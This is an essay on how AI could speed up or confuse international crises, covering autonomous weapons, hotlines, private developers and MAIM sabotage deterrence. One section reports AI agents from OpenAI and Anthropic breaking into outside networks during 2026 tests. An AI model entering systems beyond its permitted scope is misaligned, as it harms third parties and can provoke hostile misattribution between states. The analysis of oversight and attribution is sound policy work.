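Navies automated missile defence because crews have so little time to react. A missile skimming the sea at just under the speed of sound appears on a destroyer's radar about 28 kilometres away and arrives in roughly a minute and a half. A supersonic one can arrive in half a minute. Cyberattacks can also move this fast. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya, Russian malware released in 2017, took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It then spread to companies around the world that its makers may not have meant to hit.

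### How sensible rules add up to a flash war

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, presumably because that seller did not own the book and planned to buy it after getting an order. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. Eisen watched the price climb to $23.7 million before either seller noticed.

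The same arithmetic applies to drones. Suppose two navies each have software that, as a safety margin, keeps 10 per cent more drones in the air than it counts on the other side. Every round multiplies the numbers by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, so they grow about tenfold in twelve rounds. At ten seconds a round, that takes two minutes. If officers have to approve each round and take an hour over it, it takes half a day, and somebody will probably question the buildup in that time. If one side settles for 80 per cent of what it counts, the multiplier falls to 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and the numbers shrink. So either navy could stop the spiral alone, but only by accepting that it will be outnumbered.

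Weapons also have thresholds, at which a small change sets off a different kind of response. In the waters off Taiwan, a flash war might go like this:

1. A faulty sensor sends a Chinese patrol drone within two kilometres of an uncrewed American escort boat.
2. The boat's software has a rule for anything that close, and switches on its targeting radar.
3. Chinese software detects the radar, which usually comes on before a shot. It jams the signal and sends six more drones.
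4. The escort now faces jamming and seven approaching drones, which is what an attack would look like. It shoots down the nearest.
5. The Chinese rule for a drone under fire is to strike the source. One missile hits the boat and another hits the crewed destroyer behind it.

This could take less than two minutes. Each rule guards against a real danger, and an engineer reviewing only one side's rules might approve all of them. The fault appears only when the two sets of rules interact, and neither navy can test for that because each keeps its rules secret.

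### The crash that a five-second pause stopped

Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, a large American fund began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report that the two American market regulators published that September, the fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

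At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The pause covered the futures contract but not individual shares, some of which kept falling for several minutes, a few to a single cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

War has no equivalent of that exchange, which could stop all the traders at once because they were all using its system. Nobody can pause the Chinese and American navies together or undo a sinking. The traders had no reason to fear the pause, since it gave none of them an advantage. In a battle, a pause helps whichever side has just fired or needs time to reload, so each side would suspect the other of asking for one in bad faith.

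A government can still build pauses into its own weapons. A defensive system might fire on one intruder and then hold fire until an officer renewed its permission. An enemy who learned of this limit could send a cheap decoy before the real attack, so navies are unlikely to accept it for missile defence. They could accept it much more easily for patrol drones, whose loss they can tolerate.

### What wargames have tested

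*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes the best-known wargame on this subject, now nearly seven years old. Players ran a future crisis in East Asia with many autonomous weapons on both sides, and the speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much freedom their machines had in order to show resolve. Like the Tsar's partial mobilisation, this was a military step meant to send a political message, but a rival might have trouble detecting a change in the machines' autonomy, let alone reading the message correctly.

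A single game with imagined technology can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The newer published games, such as Payne's, mostly have AI play a leader or an adviser and let it reason for a whole turn, so they provide little evidence about how two defence systems would react to each other in seconds. Armed forces may have tested this in secret, and would have good reason not to publish the results.

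### Permission given in advance

Because people can't approve every shot against fast missiles, governments authorize some fire in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It exempts some systems from the senior review it otherwise requires, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. In 2018, Trump also gave the American military more freedom to carry out cyber operations without asking the White House each time.

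Pre-delegation is today's nearest equivalent to the rigid plans of 1914, and an incident from 1 August that year shows how a cancellation can arrive too late. Berlin suspended the occupation of Luxembourg that evening, but the order came too late to stop one small unit, which crossed the border at seven o'clock as planned and seized a railway station. In *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman relates that a second party soon arrived by car to say there had been a mistake, and the soldiers withdrew.

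A drone acting on standing permission might do in seconds what those soldiers did in half an hour. Its owners might also be unable to recall it if jamming has cut their link to it. An officer with a working link can withdraw permission from a thousand drones at once, but only if someone remembers that the permission exists. An expiry date would help because the permission would lapse unless someone renewed it.

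### Pressure to strike first in cyberspace

Hackers who want to shut down an enemy's port or power grid usually need access to its network beforehand, and they lose that access if the owner repairs the flaw they used or replaces the computer. In a crisis, defenders search harder and repair faster, so an attacker who expects to lose access by next week has a reason to use it today.

The United States and its allies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies this. If an American utility found such an intruder during a standoff over Taiwan, Washington would have to guess whether an attack was hours away or the hackers had been there since before the crisis.

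Striking first in cyberspace seldom gains much. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. Victims of cyberattacks may also be slower to respond with force. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Officers with access to an enemy's networks do feel pressure to move first, but that pressure is a weak reason for a government to start a war. It becomes a strong reason only if the target is something like a missile-warning system, where even a brief blackout could matter.

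### What still takes days or weeks

Most of a modern crisis unfolds slowly. India waited two weeks after the Pahalgam killings before it struck Pakistan, and Russia assembled its army around Ukraine over several months. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would need ships and soldiers that take weeks to gather, and satellites would see them gathering. AI cannot make the ships sail much faster. People also still decide whether to go to war, and they want time to consult their colleagues and think it over.

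So a flash war would more likely be a battle lasting minutes, followed by a pause in which leaders could decide whether to continue. Each side would by then have losses to explain to its public, but if those losses were only machines, the pause might be enough for diplomacy.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames with national-security professionals in which some teams lost a crewed aircraft to enemy fire and others lost a drone in an otherwise similar scenario. The teams that lost a drone tended to retaliate less.

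Real cases support Lin-Greenberg's result. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly launched a cyberattack on Iran instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire on a crewed American plane nearby. When a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor that December, the United States responded with air strikes, and a week later it killed Iran's most powerful general, Qassem Soleimani, though it also accused him of planning further attacks.

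In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart the next day, and the drone flights resumed.

If nobody retaliates for a lost drone, commanders will send drones to riskier places and shoot down more of the enemy's, which creates more chances for an accident. The restraint also depends on a person making the decision, because software will respond to a lost drone and a lost pilot in the same way unless somebody has written the difference into its rules. And this restraint offers no protection when a machine kills people, as the patrol boat does in the Taiwan scenario.

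### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Relations were already dreadful because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not certain. He later said he had doubted the warning because it showed so few missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

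Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and officers above him might also have doubted the warning, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war.

Having a few minutes to think, as Petrov did, does not always produce good judgement. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment correctly showed the plane climbing, but some of the crew, who were already fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was diving towards them. The captain thought he had no time to wait, whereas Petrov could wait for the radar. A human check works best when the person is some distance from the fighting and can be wrong for a few minutes without serious harm.

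### The US–China AI incident channel

Governments have also tried to make time for diplomacy by agreeing how to talk in a crisis. The United States and China held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try again. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the new arrangement during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

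The summit in Washington later that month produced three commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording on AI, which is nearly identical except that Trump prefers "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the military commitment appears in China's one-page statement.

| Commitment | What the two governments announced | What remained open |
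|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | A direct line between the governments for AI incidents | Who would answer, what counts as an incident, and what should happen after an alert |
| Military crisis communications | A memorandum to be signed on preventing crises between the armed forces | The detailed terms |
| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November | A separate date for the exchange |

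Reporters compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to report. Little had changed by 17 November. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

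Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision in 2001. Calls on the line between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried that line and the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. A month later Austin got through to Moscow about the loss of an American drone over the Black Sea, although the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia.

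China seems to refuse calls as a way of showing anger. That was tolerable in 2001, when China and the United States had eleven days to settle their dispute by letter. Refusing a call would be far more dangerous while automated forces on both sides were still exchanging fire.

Elmgren and Koh, writing before the September summit, proposed a design meant to avoid this problem. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military links are the first to be disrupted in a political quarrel. Officials would use it routinely for minor technical notices, so that staff would know each other and a call would not seem unusual. They would also use it for malfunctions, stolen models and attacks by criminals or terrorists, but not to argue about blame or hostile acts by either government.

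This version is probably the most likely to survive. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from the two militaries' long-running talks on safety at sea, finding that such talks last when meetings are regular and the subject stays narrow. But a narrow channel might not cover the worst incidents. In the Taiwan scenario, Beijing could use it to say quickly that its operators had lost contact with the boat, but Washington would still not know whether to believe the message. The boat's control records would be better evidence, but they might reveal how China's drones work. The channel would be more believable if China had spent the previous two years reporting small malfunctions that the United States could check for itself.

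Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve possible subjects for the dialogue. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in widely shared software. The sample is tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but these people have taken part in such negotiations.

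It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In an account carried by AsiaOne after the summit, Bessent described the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military operations but did not mention a separate expert session or a date for opening the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

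## How do private AI developers change a crisis?

Hotlines connect governments, but companies now own many of the systems that could start or worsen a crisis. In 1914 a company's role mostly ended once the shooting began. The German steelmaker Krupp had sold guns to dozens of countries. That August the German army used Krupp's heaviest howitzers to smash the Belgian forts at Liège, which were also armed with Krupp guns. Krupp could not switch off the Belgian guns or tell the German army where to aim.

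The Black Hand, a secret society, was the private group that changed the July Crisis. Its ties to Serbian military intelligence made it hard to tell whether the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was a private murder or an act of state.

An AI company can affect a crisis as a *supplier*, by refusing to sell its product for certain uses, or as an *operator*, by turning its service on or off during the fighting. It can also be the *unintended source* of an incident, when its software takes a hostile action that nobody ordered.

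### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national-security customers by early 2026 but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

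On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the March decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

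Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree. Morse reasons that the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to base a prediction on.

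The ban on autonomous warfare covered the kind of weapon that could fight a flash war. But one company's refusal stops little if a competitor accepts the work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's deadline. Refusal also works slowly. The dispute took seven months to reach an appeals ruling, and the Pentagon, despite invoking urgency, gave itself six months to remove Claude. To affect a crisis as short as that of July 1914, a supplier's limits would therefore have to be in place before it began.

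The Pentagon's worry is reasonable if a supplier can alter or withdraw a model that commanders are already using. It is weaker if the supplier states its limits before signing, though officials may answer that they can't tell in advance which kind of supplier they have. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk. A company that fears losing all its government business is less likely to refuse a dangerous use.

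### What happened with Starlink in 2022

Companies ran vital services in 1914 too. British firms operated most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, but the government put censors in their offices as war began. The clearest modern case is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. It started working in Ukraine within hours of a minister's public appeal in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it.

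The best-known story about Starlink was wrong when it first appeared. In September 2023, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk said that a year earlier Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent request to extend it. Isaacson accepted this the next day, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea.

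Musk made a military decision that would normally belong to a government, though he did not cut off an attack in progress. By Isaacson's account, he had spoken to the Russian ambassador in Washington, who warned that an attack on Crimea could bring a nuclear response. Musk also said that American sanctions barred him from offering service in Crimea. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with naval drones that October and many times afterwards, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Musk may have overrated the danger, though the outcome doesn't show how large the risk was.

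A second episode looks more like a real shutdown. In July 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the order in reporting that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut over parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance. Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones, and their attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

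In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. A contract like this gives a government more say over when the service runs, but it also makes it harder to present the company as neutral. Russia had already told the United Nations in October 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets. In a war over Taiwan, China might shoot at a company's satellites believing this was an attack on property and not on the United States, while Washington might treat it as an attack on the United States.

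### Tests that broke into other people's networks

In the summer of 2026, AI models undergoing tests entered or tried to enter networks unrelated to those tests. In the first case to become public, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in without naming the intruder. About a week later, OpenAI said one of its agents was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

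OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July (Alspach 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). Anthropic found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, and it disclosed this about a week later. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). Before it searched, Anthropic could honestly have told any of the victims that it knew of no intrusion.

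Outsiders were sometimes the first to notice an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a test on 25 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that some models had gone beyond the test's limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions aimed at third parties. OpenAI agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) cites unnamed employees who said that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

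In the most serious diplomatic case, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes health-spending statistics. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, while Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts it in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's general address. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

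The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government closed the website and began an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its strategy chief before a parliamentary committee. In Washington, the earlier Hugging Face case had already prompted a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

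Even on the later date, OpenAI took 54 days to tell Australia, longer than the whole July Crisis.

Australia is an American ally, and its deputy prime minister said the information was not particularly sensitive. Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese government network during the Taiwan standoff. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to computers in the United States and ask Washington to explain. Washington denies ordering the attack, but it would also deny an attack it had ordered. The company might not yet know that its agent was involved.

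News of the Australian breach broke during Xi's visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the breach raised the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, is more sceptical of talk about rogue machines and compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. The comparison is useful for assigning blame, since the company chose to run the test, but a country that is hit still has to work out whether the attack was deliberate.

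### The inquiry Serbia refused

*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an act and whether a government ordered it. At Sarajevo, identifying the assassin was easy because police seized Princip on the spot, but establishing whether a government had ordered the killing took years.

Vienna sent an official, Friedrich von Wiesner, to examine the evidence. On 13 July he reported that nothing proved the Serbian government had known of the plot. He did find evidence that a Serbian army major and a railway employee had supplied the weapons, and that border officials had helped the killers cross into Bosnia. The ultimatum ten days later blamed a nationalist society other than the Black Hand. The role of the intelligence chief, Dragutin Dimitrijević, became public only in 1917, when a Serbian military court tried him.

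The sixth demand in the ultimatum was for a judicial inquiry inside Serbia, with Austro-Hungarian delegates taking part. Serbia agreed to an inquiry but refused the delegates, saying their presence would break its constitution and its law on criminal procedure. It offered to share results in particular cases, and to let the international tribunal at The Hague or the great powers settle any remaining dispute.

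Austria's ministers wanted Serbia to refuse their demands, so no inquiry would have satisfied them, but other governments were still undecided. A joint investigation that reported within a week could have shown Russia and Britain whether Serbia was shielding the plotters, though it might also have exposed Dimitrijević's involvement and strengthened Austria's case.

### Would a government open its AI laboratory?

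A state attacked by a foreign company's AI would have a similar reason to ask for access. Four kinds of evidence would help, but the company would have a reason to withhold each one.

| Evidence | What it could show | Why the owner might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the test | Whether anyone told the model to attack | They reveal what the company was trying to build |
| Records of the model's actions | Which networks it entered, and when | They describe weaknesses that others could use |
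| Customer records | Whose account the model was working for | Other customers may include the armed forces |
| The model itself | Whether it does the same thing when investigators repeat the test | A rival could copy it |

It would be hard for any American president to let Chinese investigators see all this, or for Xi to let Americans into a Chinese laboratory.

 

An innocent government would therefore probably refuse, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered an intrusion. If a guilty government would refuse inspectors 99 per cent of the time and an innocent one 95 per cent, a refusal raises that chance only to about 31 per cent. In a crisis, though, officials who already suspect the other government may treat its refusal as a confession, as Austria did.

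More limited kinds of access are possible. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, though Britain is an ally and the companies have agreed to it. The two governments could have a neutral laboratory examine the records of a disputed incident and report only whether someone had ordered it. This would work only if the company had kept records that nobody could alter undetected. The governments would also have to agree on the laboratory before they needed it, whereas Serbia offered outside arbitration only minutes before the ultimatum expired.

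### What companies can see

Companies can also help with attribution, because they can see some of what their customers do. In September 2026 Anthropic said that an Iran-linked user had used Claude to gather public information on American naval forces in the region and turn it into "targeting handbooks". Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, reports that Anthropic banned the account and passed what it knew to the authorities. Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) says it was unclear whether any Iranian operation had used the material. An American company's product had given an enemy help close to the kind for which Washington punished Chinese satellite-image firms, although Anthropic had not intended this and stopped it.

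Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes, often from recovered hardware, and that AI developers can now detect some of this work themselves. One user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, was building software to plan attacks on air defences and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

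If a company found what looked like a plan of attack during a standoff, it could give Washington a valuable warning. But officials might mistake a researcher's exercise for a real plan, since armed forces study many wars that their governments never decide to fight.

Anthropic also cannot always tell who is behind an operation. It says that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably shows who carried it out, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. Some attackers use stolen accounts, so the records point to an innocent customer. Even when investigators can see what a user is doing, they may not know who the user works for. In a case of spying on Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic concluded with low confidence that the culprit was a contractor for Chinese state security, not the agency itself. Wiesner had a similar problem in 1914, when he could identify the men who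 supplied the weapons but could not establish how far up the Serbian state the plot went.

### American and Chinese companies

A Chinese AI company would find it much harder to publicly refuse its military's terms and then sue the defence ministry, as Anthropic did. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and since 2021 companies have had to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within 48 hours.

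Beijing does not direct everything Chinese companies do. In 2024 someone leaked the files of i-Soon, a Chinese firm that hacked foreign targets for police and security agencies. The files showed that i-Soon competed for contracts and sometimes stole data before it had a buyer, hoping to find one later. Such a firm might break into a network on government orders, to win a sale, or for reasons somewhere in between, and Beijing could disown the intrusion in any of these cases.

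Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download. A developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model or see what its users do with it, so nobody can act as operator, and there may be no company records for an inquiry to examine. The user with the Taiwan targets was already running another model on a private network, which Anthropic's ban could not affect.

Each government may blame the other for something a company did on its own. Beijing is used to companies that cooperate with the state, so it may not believe that an American firm acted alone. The Pentagon's campaign to make Anthropic accept its terms gives Beijing another reason for doubt, even though Anthropic's lawsuit shows that American companies can resist. Washington may likewise treat a Chinese company's blunder as government policy.

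### Private messengers

Businesspeople can sometimes talk when officials can't. In late July 1914 the shipping magnate Albert Ballin went to London with Berlin's encouragement and dined with Grey and other ministers. By Winston Churchill's later account, Ballin asked whether Britain would fight if Germany defeated France but took only some of its colonies. Ballin went home believing that Britain would probably stay out, so his informal visit strengthened one of Berlin's worst mistakes.

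AI executives and researchers might handle technical questions better than diplomats. An engineer who knows a model well could tell a foreign counterpart within hours whether a strange intrusion looked like a test gone wrong. But executives and researchers have no authority to make promises about war and peace, and they have interests of their own. For example, Musk's car company, Tesla, has one of its largest factories in Shanghai.

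On balance, private developers probably make a crisis harder to manage. Their power to refuse is most useful in peacetime, when governments are deciding what to build, and even then courts and competitors can weaken it. They can cause the most confusion in a standoff, because leaders have days to decide and a company may need weeks to find out what its own software did. Governments could reduce the delay by requiring companies to keep records of their tests and to report an intrusion abroad within a day or two. They could also name an official to receive these reports and pass them on through the new US–China incident channel, since OpenAI wrote to a general inbox when it found that it had broken into an Australian government system.

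## Does the AI race revive the motive for preventive war?

Better records and faster reporting can clear up an accident, but they do little to reassure a government that expects to be much weaker in a few years. Germany's government expected this in 1914 because Russia's "Great Programme" would enlarge the Russian peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were helping to pay for new railways towards the German frontier. Jagow recalled after the war that Moltke had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. Jagow said he refused, but by July he was making much the same argument himself.

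The programme was gradual, but its effect on Germany might have been sudden. If Russia had mobilised even a week or so faster, Germany's plan to beat France first might have stopped working.

The modern version of this fear concerns *superintelligence*, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. The first country to have it might use it to design new weapons and stay ahead permanently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that such dominance is technically possible, but warn that rivals who believed it was possible might attack to prevent it. Private ownership of the technology might not reassure those rivals. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

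### Why a promise may not be enough

Wars can start because one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, described a cause, the *commitment problem*, that remains even when both sides know everything about each other. A weakening state might accept a settlement if it could be sure the terms would last. But its rival can demand more once it is stronger, and no one can enforce the rival's promise not to.

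Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each later year counts for 0.9 of the year before. Owning all of it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now. The winner takes everything for good, and war reduces each side's payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 a year. So war now is worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5 to the declining state.

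From next year, the declining state's chance of winning will be only 0.2. Its rival could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year from fighting, so the rival would never leave the declining state more than 0.3 a year. Even if the rival hands over the whole stake this year to avoid war, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7 to the declining state. The declining state does better by fighting now.

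| Declining state's later chance of winning | Its cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.7 |

If the chance falls only to 0.4, a bargain exists. The declining state needs about 0.44 of the stake in each later year to make peace worth 5, and its rival would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid a war. But by then the declining state could expect only 0.3 from fighting, so the rival could probably offer it only that much. Peace therefore depends on the rival giving more than it has to, and on the declining state believing in advance that it will.

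Patell and Guest explain why such belief is hard to create. A government's good behaviour while others can restrain it is weak evidence of what it would do once they could not. Leaders also change, so Beijing might trust one American president's promise and still worry about the next president. Russia would have had the same trouble in 1914 if it had promised never to use its new army against Germany.

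In the last row of the table, the declining state loses 0.6 a year from war, as it might against an enemy with nuclear weapons, and fighting is worth nothing. Nuclear weapons also make decline less frightening. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He argues that if advanced AI cannot remove a rival's ability to retaliate, developing it first would not bring the kind of military advantage that justifies panic. This is a strong reply to the comparison with 1914, because Germany had no weapon that would have kept it safe from a larger Russian army.

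### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the preventive motive into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have reason to do this because a superintelligence could threaten their survival if the state controlled it, and everyone's if it escaped control.

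They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

A government that saw this coming could climb a ladder of responses:

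1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training of new models, for instance by making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants through computer networks.
4. Destroy them with missiles or bombs.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that these threats already exist and that no state could easily escape them. Large data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the threats from causing a war, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify the sites.

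In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States came to accept China as a nuclear power. So a government can see a dangerous rival rising, have the means to strike, and still decide that waiting is safer.

### Where would the line be?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critical reply in March 2025. Mazarr develops it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

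Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes the same point about red lines by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step looks worth a war. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The attacker would take an enormous risk for what might be only a delay. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

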